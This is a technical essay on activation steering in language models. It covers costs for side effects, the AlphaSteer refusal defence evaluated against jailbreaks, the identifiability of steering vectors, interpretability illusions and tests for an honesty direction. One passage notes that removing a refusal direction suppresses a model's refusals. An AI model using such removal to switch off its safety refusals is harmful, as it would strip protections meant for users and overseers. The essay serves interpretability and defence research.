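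These experiments show that passing through unusual activations can produce unusual outputs, but not which edit has the smallest side effects. The two paths that Wurgaft and colleagues compared have the same endpoints, so they differ only in their intermediate steps. But someone who wants a model to be more formal chooses one edit and uses it throughout, so the endpoint matters more. The experiments also tested only single-word answers to narrow questions, not mathematics or refusals on other prompts.

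The manifold cost also differs from the Mahalanobis cost. In the version that Wurgaft and colleagues define, the penalty for a step depends on where the activation is, but not on the step's direction. This can describe a ring, where the centre is unusual even though it lies between common activations. The Mahalanobis distance can't, because it is zero at the average activation, which for a ring is the empty centre.

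Small departures from natural activations may do little harm. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that later layers pull a disturbed activation back towards a natural region, or basin, and that steering works by moving it into a different basin. If so, the harm could stay near zero for small edits and then rise abruptly, a pattern that a sum of squares describes poorly whichever matrix we choose.

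### What difference-in-means already chooses

Penalizing changes in rare directions more heavily is connected to the most common steering method. If formality is the sum of the two activation numbers in the example, and the numbers follow bell curves, then natural activations with a formality score 1 higher have a first number 0.2 higher and a second number 0.8 higher on average. The second number differs more because it has four times the variance. These differences form the vector (0.2, 0.8), which is also the vector with the smallest penalty when changes in rare directions are penalized more heavily.

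In general, with a covariance matrix S, the vector that the rare-direction cost selects is

v* = cSg / (gᵀSg)

which is also the average difference between natural activations whose scores differ by c, under the same bell-curve assumption. A difference-in-means vector estimates something similar from prompts with high and low scores. In this idealised case, therefore, a researcher who uses difference-in-means already follows the rule that protects rare directions.

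COAST takes a difference-in-means vector d as its target direction, which in the example is proportional to (1, 4). If we ignore the requirement to preserve length, COAST moves the activation along Σ⁻¹d, which is proportional to (1, 1). Scaled to raise formality by 1, the edit is (0.5, 0.5), the shortest vector with that effect. But (0.8, 0.2) raises formality by the same amount and disturbs the activation less by COAST's own measure. COAST misses this edit because it fixes the alignment with d instead of the effect on formality. Real activations don't follow these assumptions exactly, but the example shows how much the choice of constraint can matter, even with the same cost matrix.

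Both sides use a direction's frequency as a proxy for the harm of pushing along it. Ostrow and colleagues' example showed that frequency and the response of later layers need not match, so either rule could be wrong for a given model. Comparing edits with the same behavioural effect would test both rules. Yang and colleagues evaluated a rotation method, but not COAST.

### Edits that vanish on ordinary prompts

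We can try to forbid disturbance on a chosen set of prompts instead of penalising it. A fixed steering vector can't do this, because it moves the activation by the same amount on every prompt. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore makes the edit depend on the activation. It adds Δh to the activation h, where Δ is a matrix computed in advance. The aim is for Δh to be zero on benign prompts and equal to a refusal vector r on harmful ones.

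The method first collects activations on benign prompts and finds the directions in which they are smallest. It takes a chosen percentage of these directions and treats the benign activity there as zero. It then restricts Δ to respond only to the part of an activation that lies in those directions. Finally, it uses regression, with a penalty on large entries, to choose the Δ that best turns harmful activations into r.

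Suppose the benign activations are (2, 0) and (3, 0), and a harmful one is (2, 1). Without the penalty on large entries, the method finds an edit that adds r times the second number. This adds nothing on the benign prompts, where the second number is zero, and exactly r on the harmful one. The edit ignores the first number, which is 2 for both the harmful prompt and the first benign prompt.

The null space here is that of the benign activations, not the Jacobian. It determines which activations trigger the edit. The edit then pushes those activations in the direction r, to which the later layers respond strongly. Side effects stay small because the edit barely changes activations on the benign prompts, where a larger push along r would do considerable harm.

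Sheng and colleagues tested this on three models, with seven kinds of jailbreak applied to 100 harmful questions. They also measured utility by averaging scores on two mathematics tests, a test of general instructions and a test of whether the model answers safe questions that sound dangerous. The table compares AlphaSteer with adding r on every prompt. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of jailbreaks that failed, and the last three give the utility score.

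| Model | Defence, unsteered | Defence, r everywhere | Defence, AlphaSteer | Utility, unsteered | Utility, r everywhere | Utility, AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 100.0 | 91.9 | 67.1 | 29.1 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24.7 | 99.4 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

In Gemma, the two edits blocked almost the same share of jailbreaks, but one left utility nearly unchanged and the other reduced it almost to zero. This is one of the clearest cases of edits with similar target effects and very different side effects. The target effects don't match exactly, though, and the mismatch can be large. In Llama, AlphaSteer blocked only 63% of one type of jailbreak, while the plain vector blocked all of them. A weaker version of the plain vector might also have blocked slightly fewer jailbreaks while reducing utility much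 less.

The guarantee covers only activations like those in the benign sample. In the example above, a harmless but unusual prompt whose second number is 0.3 receives 30% of the refusal vector. Safe questions that sound dangerous test this weakness, and in Sheng and colleagues' experiments the share of them that the model answered fell by 1.2 to 2.8 percentage points. The opposite error is also possible, because a harmful prompt whose activation is close to the benign ones will receive almost none of the vector.

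*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), by another team, reports less favourable results for AlphaSteer. The paper proposes a rival method that adjusts the steering strength at each token. The comparison measures side effects by accuracy on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, across a range of strengths. AlphaSteer had worse trade-offs than the rival method in all three models tested, especially Qwen 2.5 7B, where Sheng and colleagues had found a utility loss of less than two points. Each team tested its own method against a competitor's, so an independent comparison would be more informative.

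### Penalising changes in the output

An edit can also change activations on unrelated prompts without changing what the model writes. To allow this, we can penalise changes in the output instead. We choose a set of unrelated prompts, record the unsteered model's next-token probabilities, and train the steering vector to minimise

target loss + λ × average KL divergence on unrelated prompts

The target loss measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour, and λ sets the weight on changes in the recorded probabilities. The narrow medical-advice vector described earlier came from this kind of training.

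For small edits, this is another minimum-cost problem. The average KL divergence is approximately ½vᵀFv, where F is the average over the unrelated prompts of

Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

Here J is the Jacobian and p is the vector of the model's next-token probabilities. A direction carries a high penalty if pushing along it changes those probabilities, regardless of how much natural activations vary along it.

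Wurgaft and colleagues define a penalty of the same form, using a different distance between probabilities. They searched for activations that would make the output follow its natural path, for example from Thursday to Sunday through the days in between. These paths resembled the manifold of natural activations more closely than straight lines did. They conclude that a penalty based on outputs and one based on natural activations lead to nearly the same edits. However, they restricted the search to the 32 directions in which natural activations vary most. This excluded rare directions even if those would have worked equally well, so we can't conclude from the search whether such directions are safe.

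A KL penalty gives little weight to changes where the model is nearly certain. Suppose only two tokens are possible and an edit raises the logit of one of them by 1. The penalty is about 0.12 if the two were equally likely, but about 0.005 if that token had a probability of 99%. The edit may therefore change the model's margins on confident answers while adding little to the penalty, and those changes could matter when someone combines the edit with another.

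The penalty also weakens the target effect. Suppose the target loss is the squared distance from the goal, (g·v − c)², and λ multiplies the term vᵀΣv from the first example. With λ = 0.25, training gives (0.67, 0.17), which points in the same direction as (0.8, 0.2) but raises the target by only 0.83. Multiplying the vector by 1.2 restores the full effect. This weakening may partly explain why the penalty in *The Halt Vector* also reduced the intended movement.

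The choice of unrelated prompts matters here, as it did for the medical-advice vector. If none of them involves arithmetic, F may assign a low penalty to a direction that arithmetic depends on, which makes training more likely to use that direction.

### A procedure for choosing

The edit that disturbs the model least depends on what we want to preserve, so we should decide that before comparing edits. For example, a company that wants its customer-service model to be more polite should first state the target, such as a rise of 0.5 points on a four-point politeness scale, averaged over a fixed set of customer messages. It should also name the judge that assigns the scores and check some of them against human ratings.

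The next step is to list the behaviours the edit should preserve and set a limit on how much each may change. The company might accept a one-point loss in accuracy on questions about its products but no measurable increase in unsafe answers. Separate limits prevent a gain on one behaviour from hiding a loss on another, as can happen with a composite score. The list should include behaviours that seem unrelated to politeness, some of which can come from forecasts of side effects. The company should set aside part of the list, along with some new prompts, for a final test.

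The company can then build several edits to compare. A reasonable set would include a difference-in-means vector, a rotation with and without a cost matrix, and a vector trained with an output penalty. It would also include a written instruction, because Yang and colleagues found that prompting was hard to beat. The company should adjust each edit until it raises politeness by 0.5 points, and discard any that exceed a limit. Yang and colleagues also measured how much each method's results vary when the training examples change. Repeating the company's comparison with vectors built from different examples would show whether one method is really better or only did well because of the examples chosen.

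The chosen edit needs a new test, because picking the edit with the smallest measured side effect favours edits whose measurements happened to come out low. If ten edits are equally harmful and each measurement has a standard error of two points, the best of the ten will look about three points better than it is. The behaviours and prompts that the company set aside give an estimate without this bias. They should include settings unlike those used to choose the edit. When Yang and colleagues switched from English to other languages, the target effect often survived, but relevance and fluency tended to suffer more.

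Finally, the company should report every edit it considered, with its recipe, strength and full list of measured changes. Readers can use the number of edits tried to judge how much luck may have contributed to the chosen edit's result. The company should also disclose if two edits passed every test, because another user may care about a behaviour on which they differ.

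## Assumptions that would single out one vector, and what steering shows about representation

A company can choose between edits with the same behavioural effect by measuring their side effects. Those measurements don't show which vector, if any, the model uses, because any vector with the right effects would do equally well on them. Singling out one vector requires an assumption that rules out the others.

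### Four identifying conditions

In the February version of their paper, Venkatesh and Kurapath claimed that any of four assumptions would make steering vectors identifiable up to scale and order (Proposition 2). The assumptions are independent factors, sparse vectors, data from several environments, and consistency across layers.

The independence condition assumes that each activation is a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by a factor such as formality or politeness. Independent component analysis, a standard statistical method, can recover these directions from the activations alone. It requires that the factors are statistically independent, that at most one of them follows a bell curve, and that no direction is a combination of the others.

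Suppose there are two factors, formality and politeness, and each is either on or off. The activations fall on the four corners of a parallelogram whose sides are the two directions. If both factors followed bell curves, the activations would form an oval cloud with no corners, and many pairs of directions would fit it equally well. If the two always occurred together, we would see only two opposite corners, which don't determine the sides.

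Venkatesh and Kurapath admit that independence is an idealisation. Formal letters tend to be polite, for example, so formality and politeness are not independent. The method also doesn't use the model's outputs, so it may return a direction that has no effect on later layers. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an online essay, raises this problem for any method that splits activations into features without checking how the model uses them.

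The sparsity condition assumes that only a few of the steering vector's numbers are nonzero. Suppose an activation has three numbers, and we know from the outputs that v₁ + v₃ = 1 and v₂ + v₃ = 1. The vectors (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) all fit, as do infinitely many others. But only (0, 0, 1) has a single nonzero number, so it must be the true vector if we know that the true vector has just one.

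This works only if different sparse vectors have different effects. Two vectors with at most s nonzero numbers differ in at most 2s places, so their effects will differ if the Jacobian J roughly preserves the length of every vector with up to 2s nonzero numbers. The theorem Venkatesh and Kurapath use allows J to change the squared length by at most about 41%. They say that Jacobians in language models typically don't satisfy this condition automatically. Measurements by Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that they fall far short of it, since a few directions dominated the response of Llama's layers.

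Sparsity also depends on the coordinates. The vector (1, 0) has one nonzero number, but if we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, it becomes (0.71, 0.71), which has two. We could rotate all the activations in a model and adjust the weights to compensate without changing the outputs, so we can't tell from the outputs which coordinates the vector should be sparse in. Cheng and colleagues showed that a refusal vector can still work with most of its numbers set to zero, but this doesn't show that the model's own refusal vector is sparse.

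With several environments, we can look for a predictor that reads formality from the activations equally well in all of them. Suppose formal texts are longer than casual ones among emails but shorter among product reviews. A predictor that relies on length would need a positive weight on length for emails and a negative one for reviews, so we can reject it. We couldn't reject it if formal texts were longer in every environment.

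The proof for this condition also assumes no hidden common causes and at least one more environment than factors. Even then, as Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge, the condition identifies the factors only up to an invertible transformation. For example, it can't distinguish the pair (formality, politeness) from the pair (formality + politeness, politeness).

The last condition relates the steering vectors at successive layers. If v is the steering vector at one layer and a matrix W describes how that layer transforms a vector added to its input, the steering vector at the next layer should be close to Wv. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that W generally maps a direction that doesn't affect the outputs to one that does, so each extra layer rules out more false candidates.

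But if W is the layer's actual first-order response, this can't happen. A push at one layer affects the logits only through the next layer, so the chain rule gives

J at this layer = (J at the next layer) × W

If v₀ has no effect at this layer, Wv₀ has no effect at the next. For example, suppose W swaps the two numbers in an activation and the output depends only on the first number after the swap. Before the swap, (1, 0) has no effect. W turns it into (0, 1), which has no effect after the swap. The null space is different at the two layers, but W maps one into the other, so v and v + v₀ are equally consistent. We could rule out v + v₀ if we knew the right vector at the next layer, but then we would have to explain how we identified that vector.

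According to the appendix, consistency across layers doesn't guarantee a unique vector, but the conference abstract lists all four conditions as ways to recover identifiability. The April version of the paper omits Proposition 2. It still calls for structural constraints, but includes the caveat that the experiments don't test whether independence, sparsity or invariance would make the vectors identifiable.

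### Identifying vectors from sparse changes

A more promising use of sparsity is to assume that two texts differ in only a few concepts, rather than that a vector has only a few nonzero numbers. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) develops a method based on this assumption. One example pairs a description of a pretty, pink, matte, round frame with one of an ugly, grey, metallic, round frame. Three concepts change, while the shape and the object stay the same.

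The method needs no labels for which concepts changed. For each pair of texts, it subtracts one text's final-layer activation from the other's, then trains a small network on the differences. An encoder turns each difference into a list of numbers, one per concept, and a decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction and sums the results. Training minimises the error in reconstructing the difference while keeping the list sparse.

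Joshi and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the decoder's directions are the true concept directions, up to order and scale. Without the sparsity requirement, any invertible mixture of those directions would reconstruct the differences equally well. For example, if the true directions are a and b, and each pair of texts differs in only one concept, a decoder that has learned a and b needs one nonzero number per pair. A decoder that has learned a + b and b needs two nonzero numbers for a change in the first concept, because a = (a + b) − b. In the proof, every mixture other than a reordering or rescaling makes the lists less sparse on average.

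This condition doesn't depend on the activation's coordinates, unlike the sparsity condition of Venkatesh and Kurapath. If we rotate all the activations, the learned directions rotate with them and the lists stay the same.

The theorem also requires that the activation depend linearly on the concepts and that the directions of the changing concepts be linearly independent, so there can't be more changing concepts than the activation has dimensions. For each concept, every other concept must change in at least one pair where that concept stays fixed. Concepts can therefore be correlated, but no two can always change together.

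Joshi and colleagues tested the method mainly on Gemma-2-2B, with word pairs built to differ in known concepts and with four existing datasets. They measured the correlation between the learned dimensions and the concept labels, where 1 means a perfect match apart from order and scale. The table compares their method with GemmaScope, a set of ordinary sparse autoencoders, and with a linear probe, a classifier trained directly on the labels.

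| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs, language | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Word pairs, gender | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Word pairs, two concepts | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Word pairs, two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

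The method's advantage was by far the largest with correlated concepts, as expected from the theory. On the refusal data it barely beat GemmaScope, and the probe did better on all four existing datasets. Researchers who have good labels therefore have little reason not to use them.

Joshi and colleagues measured steering accuracy by comparing each learned direction with the actual difference between two activations that differ in one concept. An English-to-French direction learned from words for occupations also matched the difference for household objects, while the ordinary autoencoders did no better than simple baselines. They also steered Gemma towards female pronouns in sentences about stereotypically male jobs. Their vector produced more female pronouns at lower strengths than GemmaScope's did, although a lower strength is an advantage only if the vectors are equally long.

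Steering well may not depend closely on identifying a vector. The theorem assumes that the list has exactly one number per changing concept, but when Joshi and colleagues made the list longer, steering accuracy rose even though the match with the concept labels fell substantially.

### Angles that the outputs don't determine

Researchers usually compare an identified vector with another by computing their cosine similarity. This requires an inner product, a rule such as the dot product that determines lengths and angles. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, showed that a model's outputs don't determine which inner product to use.

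In their set-up, each token has an output vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the final activation. Suppose that subtracting the output vector for "king" from the one for "queen" gives (1, 0), and subtracting it from the one for "roi", French for "king", gives (1, 1). The first difference represents gender and the second represents language, and the angle between them is 45 degrees. If the final activation is (2, 3), the logit for "queen" is 2 higher than the logit for "king", and the logit for "roi" is 5 higher.

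Suppose we now subtract the second number from the first in every output vector, and change the activation to (2, 5). The differences become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular, but the gaps between the logits are still 2 and 5. We can make the same kind of change with any invertible matrix if we transform the activations to compensate. The training objective depends only on the model's output probabilities, so it doesn't favour either version.

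The 45-degree angle is still a fact about the original weights. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) accept this in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, but argue that to draw a more general conclusion, researchers must show that such angles are stable across training runs.

Park and colleagues propose choosing an inner product that makes concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently. Gender and language qualify, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian don't, because a word can't undergo both changes at once. Their causal inner product replaces the dot product x·y with xᵀMy for a suitable matrix M.

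The matrix also converts a direction for reading a concept into one for steering it. In the example, M has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and multiplying it by the gender direction (1, 0) gives the steering vector (1, −1). Adding this vector to the final activation raises "queen" relative to "king" by 1 and leaves the gap between "roi" and "king" unchanged at 5. Adding (1, 0) instead would also raise "roi" relative to "king" by 1, which is a side effect on language. So the direction that best describes a concept in the output vectors may be the wrong one to add.

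Finding M directly would require the directions of a very large number of concepts, so Park and colleagues also assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, its values for two freely varying concepts are uncorrelated. For example, knowing that the word is French should barely help us guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. The inverse covariance matrix of the output vectors is one choice of M that fits this assumption.

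Experiments with Llama 2 supported the approach. However, *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that it needs pairs of single tokens that differ in the concept, and truthfulness has no such pairs. One pair can also fit several concepts. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the perpendicular directions appear almost everywhere, even where the theory gives no reason to expect them, so finding them is weak evidence that the inner product reflects meaning. The approach also concerns the final activation, whereas most people steer at a middle layer.

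### From steering honesty to an honesty direction

Adding a vector to a model's activations shows how later layers respond to that change. If the model becomes more honest, this is only part of the evidence needed to conclude that the vector is the model's honesty direction. The unsteered model's activations must also differ along the vector depending on whether it answers honestly, and later layers must use that difference to produce the answer.

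There is a reasonable case for the conclusion, especially with a difference-in-means vector. The vector is computed from unsteered activations, so it reflects something that already varied between honest and dishonest prompts. If it also works on new topics, it probably doesn't depend on a peculiarity of the original prompts. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of language model theory, describes work by Marks and Tegmark in which a linear probe distinguished true from false statements across a range of topics and datasets.

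The survey also describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, linear properties hold either in all models with identical output distributions or in none of them. When those conditions hold, linear structure isn't specific to one set of weights, but the theorem doesn't identify which vector in a given model represents honesty.

Transfer can't single out one vector either. The search for coding vectors found hundreds of perpendicular vectors that made the model write code, reportedly on several kinds of prompt, and at most one of them can be the direction for code. Even a good truth direction might not be an honesty direction, because a model can represent a statement as false and still assert it.

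A steering vector can point the same way as a probe's weights because both contain the same mistake. People also commonly treat this agreement as evidence that two methods have found the same thing, but a probe can pick up anything that correlates with its labels. Park and colleagues give the example of French texts that are disproportionately about men, from which a probe for language could learn something about gender. A steering vector computed from the same texts may pick up gender too.

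Yao and colleagues raise a more basic objection. We add a steering vector to activations, while a probe turns an activation into a score, so a change of coordinates affects them differently. Suppose both are (1, 1), with a cosine similarity of 1, and we multiply the first coordinate of every activation by 10. The steering vector becomes (10, 1), and the probe becomes (0.1, 1) so that it still gives the same scores. Their cosine similarity falls to 0.20, although both still do the same thing as before.

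The cosine is therefore meaningful only in a stated geometry. We can avoid this problem by measuring how much the steering vector raises the probe's score, which is the dot product of the two and equals 2 in both versions of the example. Venkatesh and Kurapath overlook the distinction between reading a factor and steering it in their several-environments proof, where they learn a function that reads a factor from the activations and then use its gradient as a steering vector.

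### Effects through inactive pathways

An edit can also change behaviour through a part of the model that normally does nothing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, investigated this with activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on two prompts and copies part of the activations from one run into the other. If the answer changes accordingly, the copied part seems to contain the relevant information. According to the paper, the patch may instead have activated a "dormant parallel pathway".

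In one case, the model had to work out which of two people should receive something. Copying a single direction at one layer changed the predicted probabilities substantially, but copying all the activations from that part of the layer did not. If the direction contained the information the model used there, copying everything should have changed the probabilities too.

For example, suppose part of a model produces two numbers. The first is −1 for prompts of type A and 1 for type B, but later layers ignore it. Later layers add the second number to the output, but it is always 0. The output is computed elsewhere in the model and is also −1 for type A and 1 for type B.

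We run a prompt of type A, which gives (−1, 0), and copy in the component along (1, 1) from a prompt of type B, which gives (1, 0). The result is (0, 1), and the output rises from −1 to 0, halfway to the answer for type B. If we copy both numbers instead, we get (1, 0) and the output stays at −1. Copying the component along (1, 1) has an effect because the first number differs between the prompts and the second can change the output, but the model doesn't use either number to produce its answer.

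Other researchers replied, rejecting the word "illusion" for such cases and calling them discoveries about distributed representations, in which several numbers jointly encode a concept. They argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition covers essentially any patch whose result has a component that the next weights map to zero, and that ordinary activation patching often produces such results.

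The reply is right that an ignored component isn't suspicious in itself. Suppose both numbers in the example were −1 for type A and 1 for type B. A patch along (1, 1) would still change the first number, which later layers ignore, but it would give the second number a value it normally has for type B. It matters more whether the part that produces the effect also varies with the concept when nobody intervenes. In the original example it doesn't, so the patch shows that the model can produce the answer this way, but not that it normally does.

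The same problem can arise in steering. In the original example, gradient descent could find (0, 1), which raises the output through the inactive number. Difference-in-means gives (2, 0), which has no effect on the output. But if a small accidental difference between the prompts changes the vector to (2, 0.1), steering at a strength of 10 raises the output by 1, entirely because of the accidental 0.1.

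### Tests on the unsteered model

We can look for the vector in the model's ordinary activations. For honesty, we can give the unsteered model new prompts that it sometimes answers honestly and sometimes doesn't, and check whether activations along the vector differ between honest and dishonest answers. The prompts should vary in topic and length so that honesty doesn't coincide with either. If activations along the vector never vary with honesty, the vector can't be how the model represents honesty, even if it steers well.

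We can also remove the activation's component along the vector and check whether the model becomes less honest. Arditi and others added a difference-in-means vector to induce refusals and removed the same direction to suppress them, a well-known use of this test that Yao and colleagues discuss. Together, these results are stronger evidence than steering alone. But removal has the same result for any nonzero multiple of the vector, including its opposite, so we can't use it to learn how far the model normally moves along the direction.

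Neither test is conclusive. In the example with the inactive number, the activations do vary along (1, 1), because the first number varies. Removing that direction turns (−1, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5). The outputs change from −1 and 1 to −0.5 and 0.5. The model seems to have lost half of its ability to distinguish the two types of prompt, but the removal has activated the second number, which was always 0 before.

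To detect this, we can split the vector into the part that later layers respond to and the part they ignore, and test each part separately. Here, (1, 0) varies with the type of prompt and (0, 1) never varies, but removing either one doesn't change the output, so neither part passes both tests. In the residual stream, later layers might not ignore any direction completely, so we can only split the vector approximately into strongly and weakly read directions.

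The removal test can also miss a direction the model uses, because removing it may leave the behaviour intact if other directions carry the same information. Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that affect refusal and barely affect one another, so a model may likewise have no single honesty direction. In that case, even unlimited data would not single out one vector as the model's honesty direction.

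### An identified vector can still have side effects

Joshi and colleagues warn that a steering vector that mixes several concepts may change properties unrelated to the target. Identifying the right vector would remove this source of side effects, as it did for gender and language in the example based on Park and colleagues' method. But a model may also use the concept itself for several purposes, so steering with the right vector could still have side effects.

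Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first represents honesty, and raising it by 1 adds 1 to the model's honesty and 1 to its bluntness. The second is always 0 in ordinary use, and raising it by 1 adds 1 to honesty without changing bluntness. The model's own honesty direction is (1, 0), and every test on the unsteered model would favour it. But (0, 1) is still the better choice for someone who wants an honest but tactful model, provided it has no worse effects on other behaviours.

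Edward Turner and colleagues constrained side effects and found a narrow vector for bad medical advice that differs from the general one. They didn't need to know which of the two, if either, was the model's own direction for bad medical advice.
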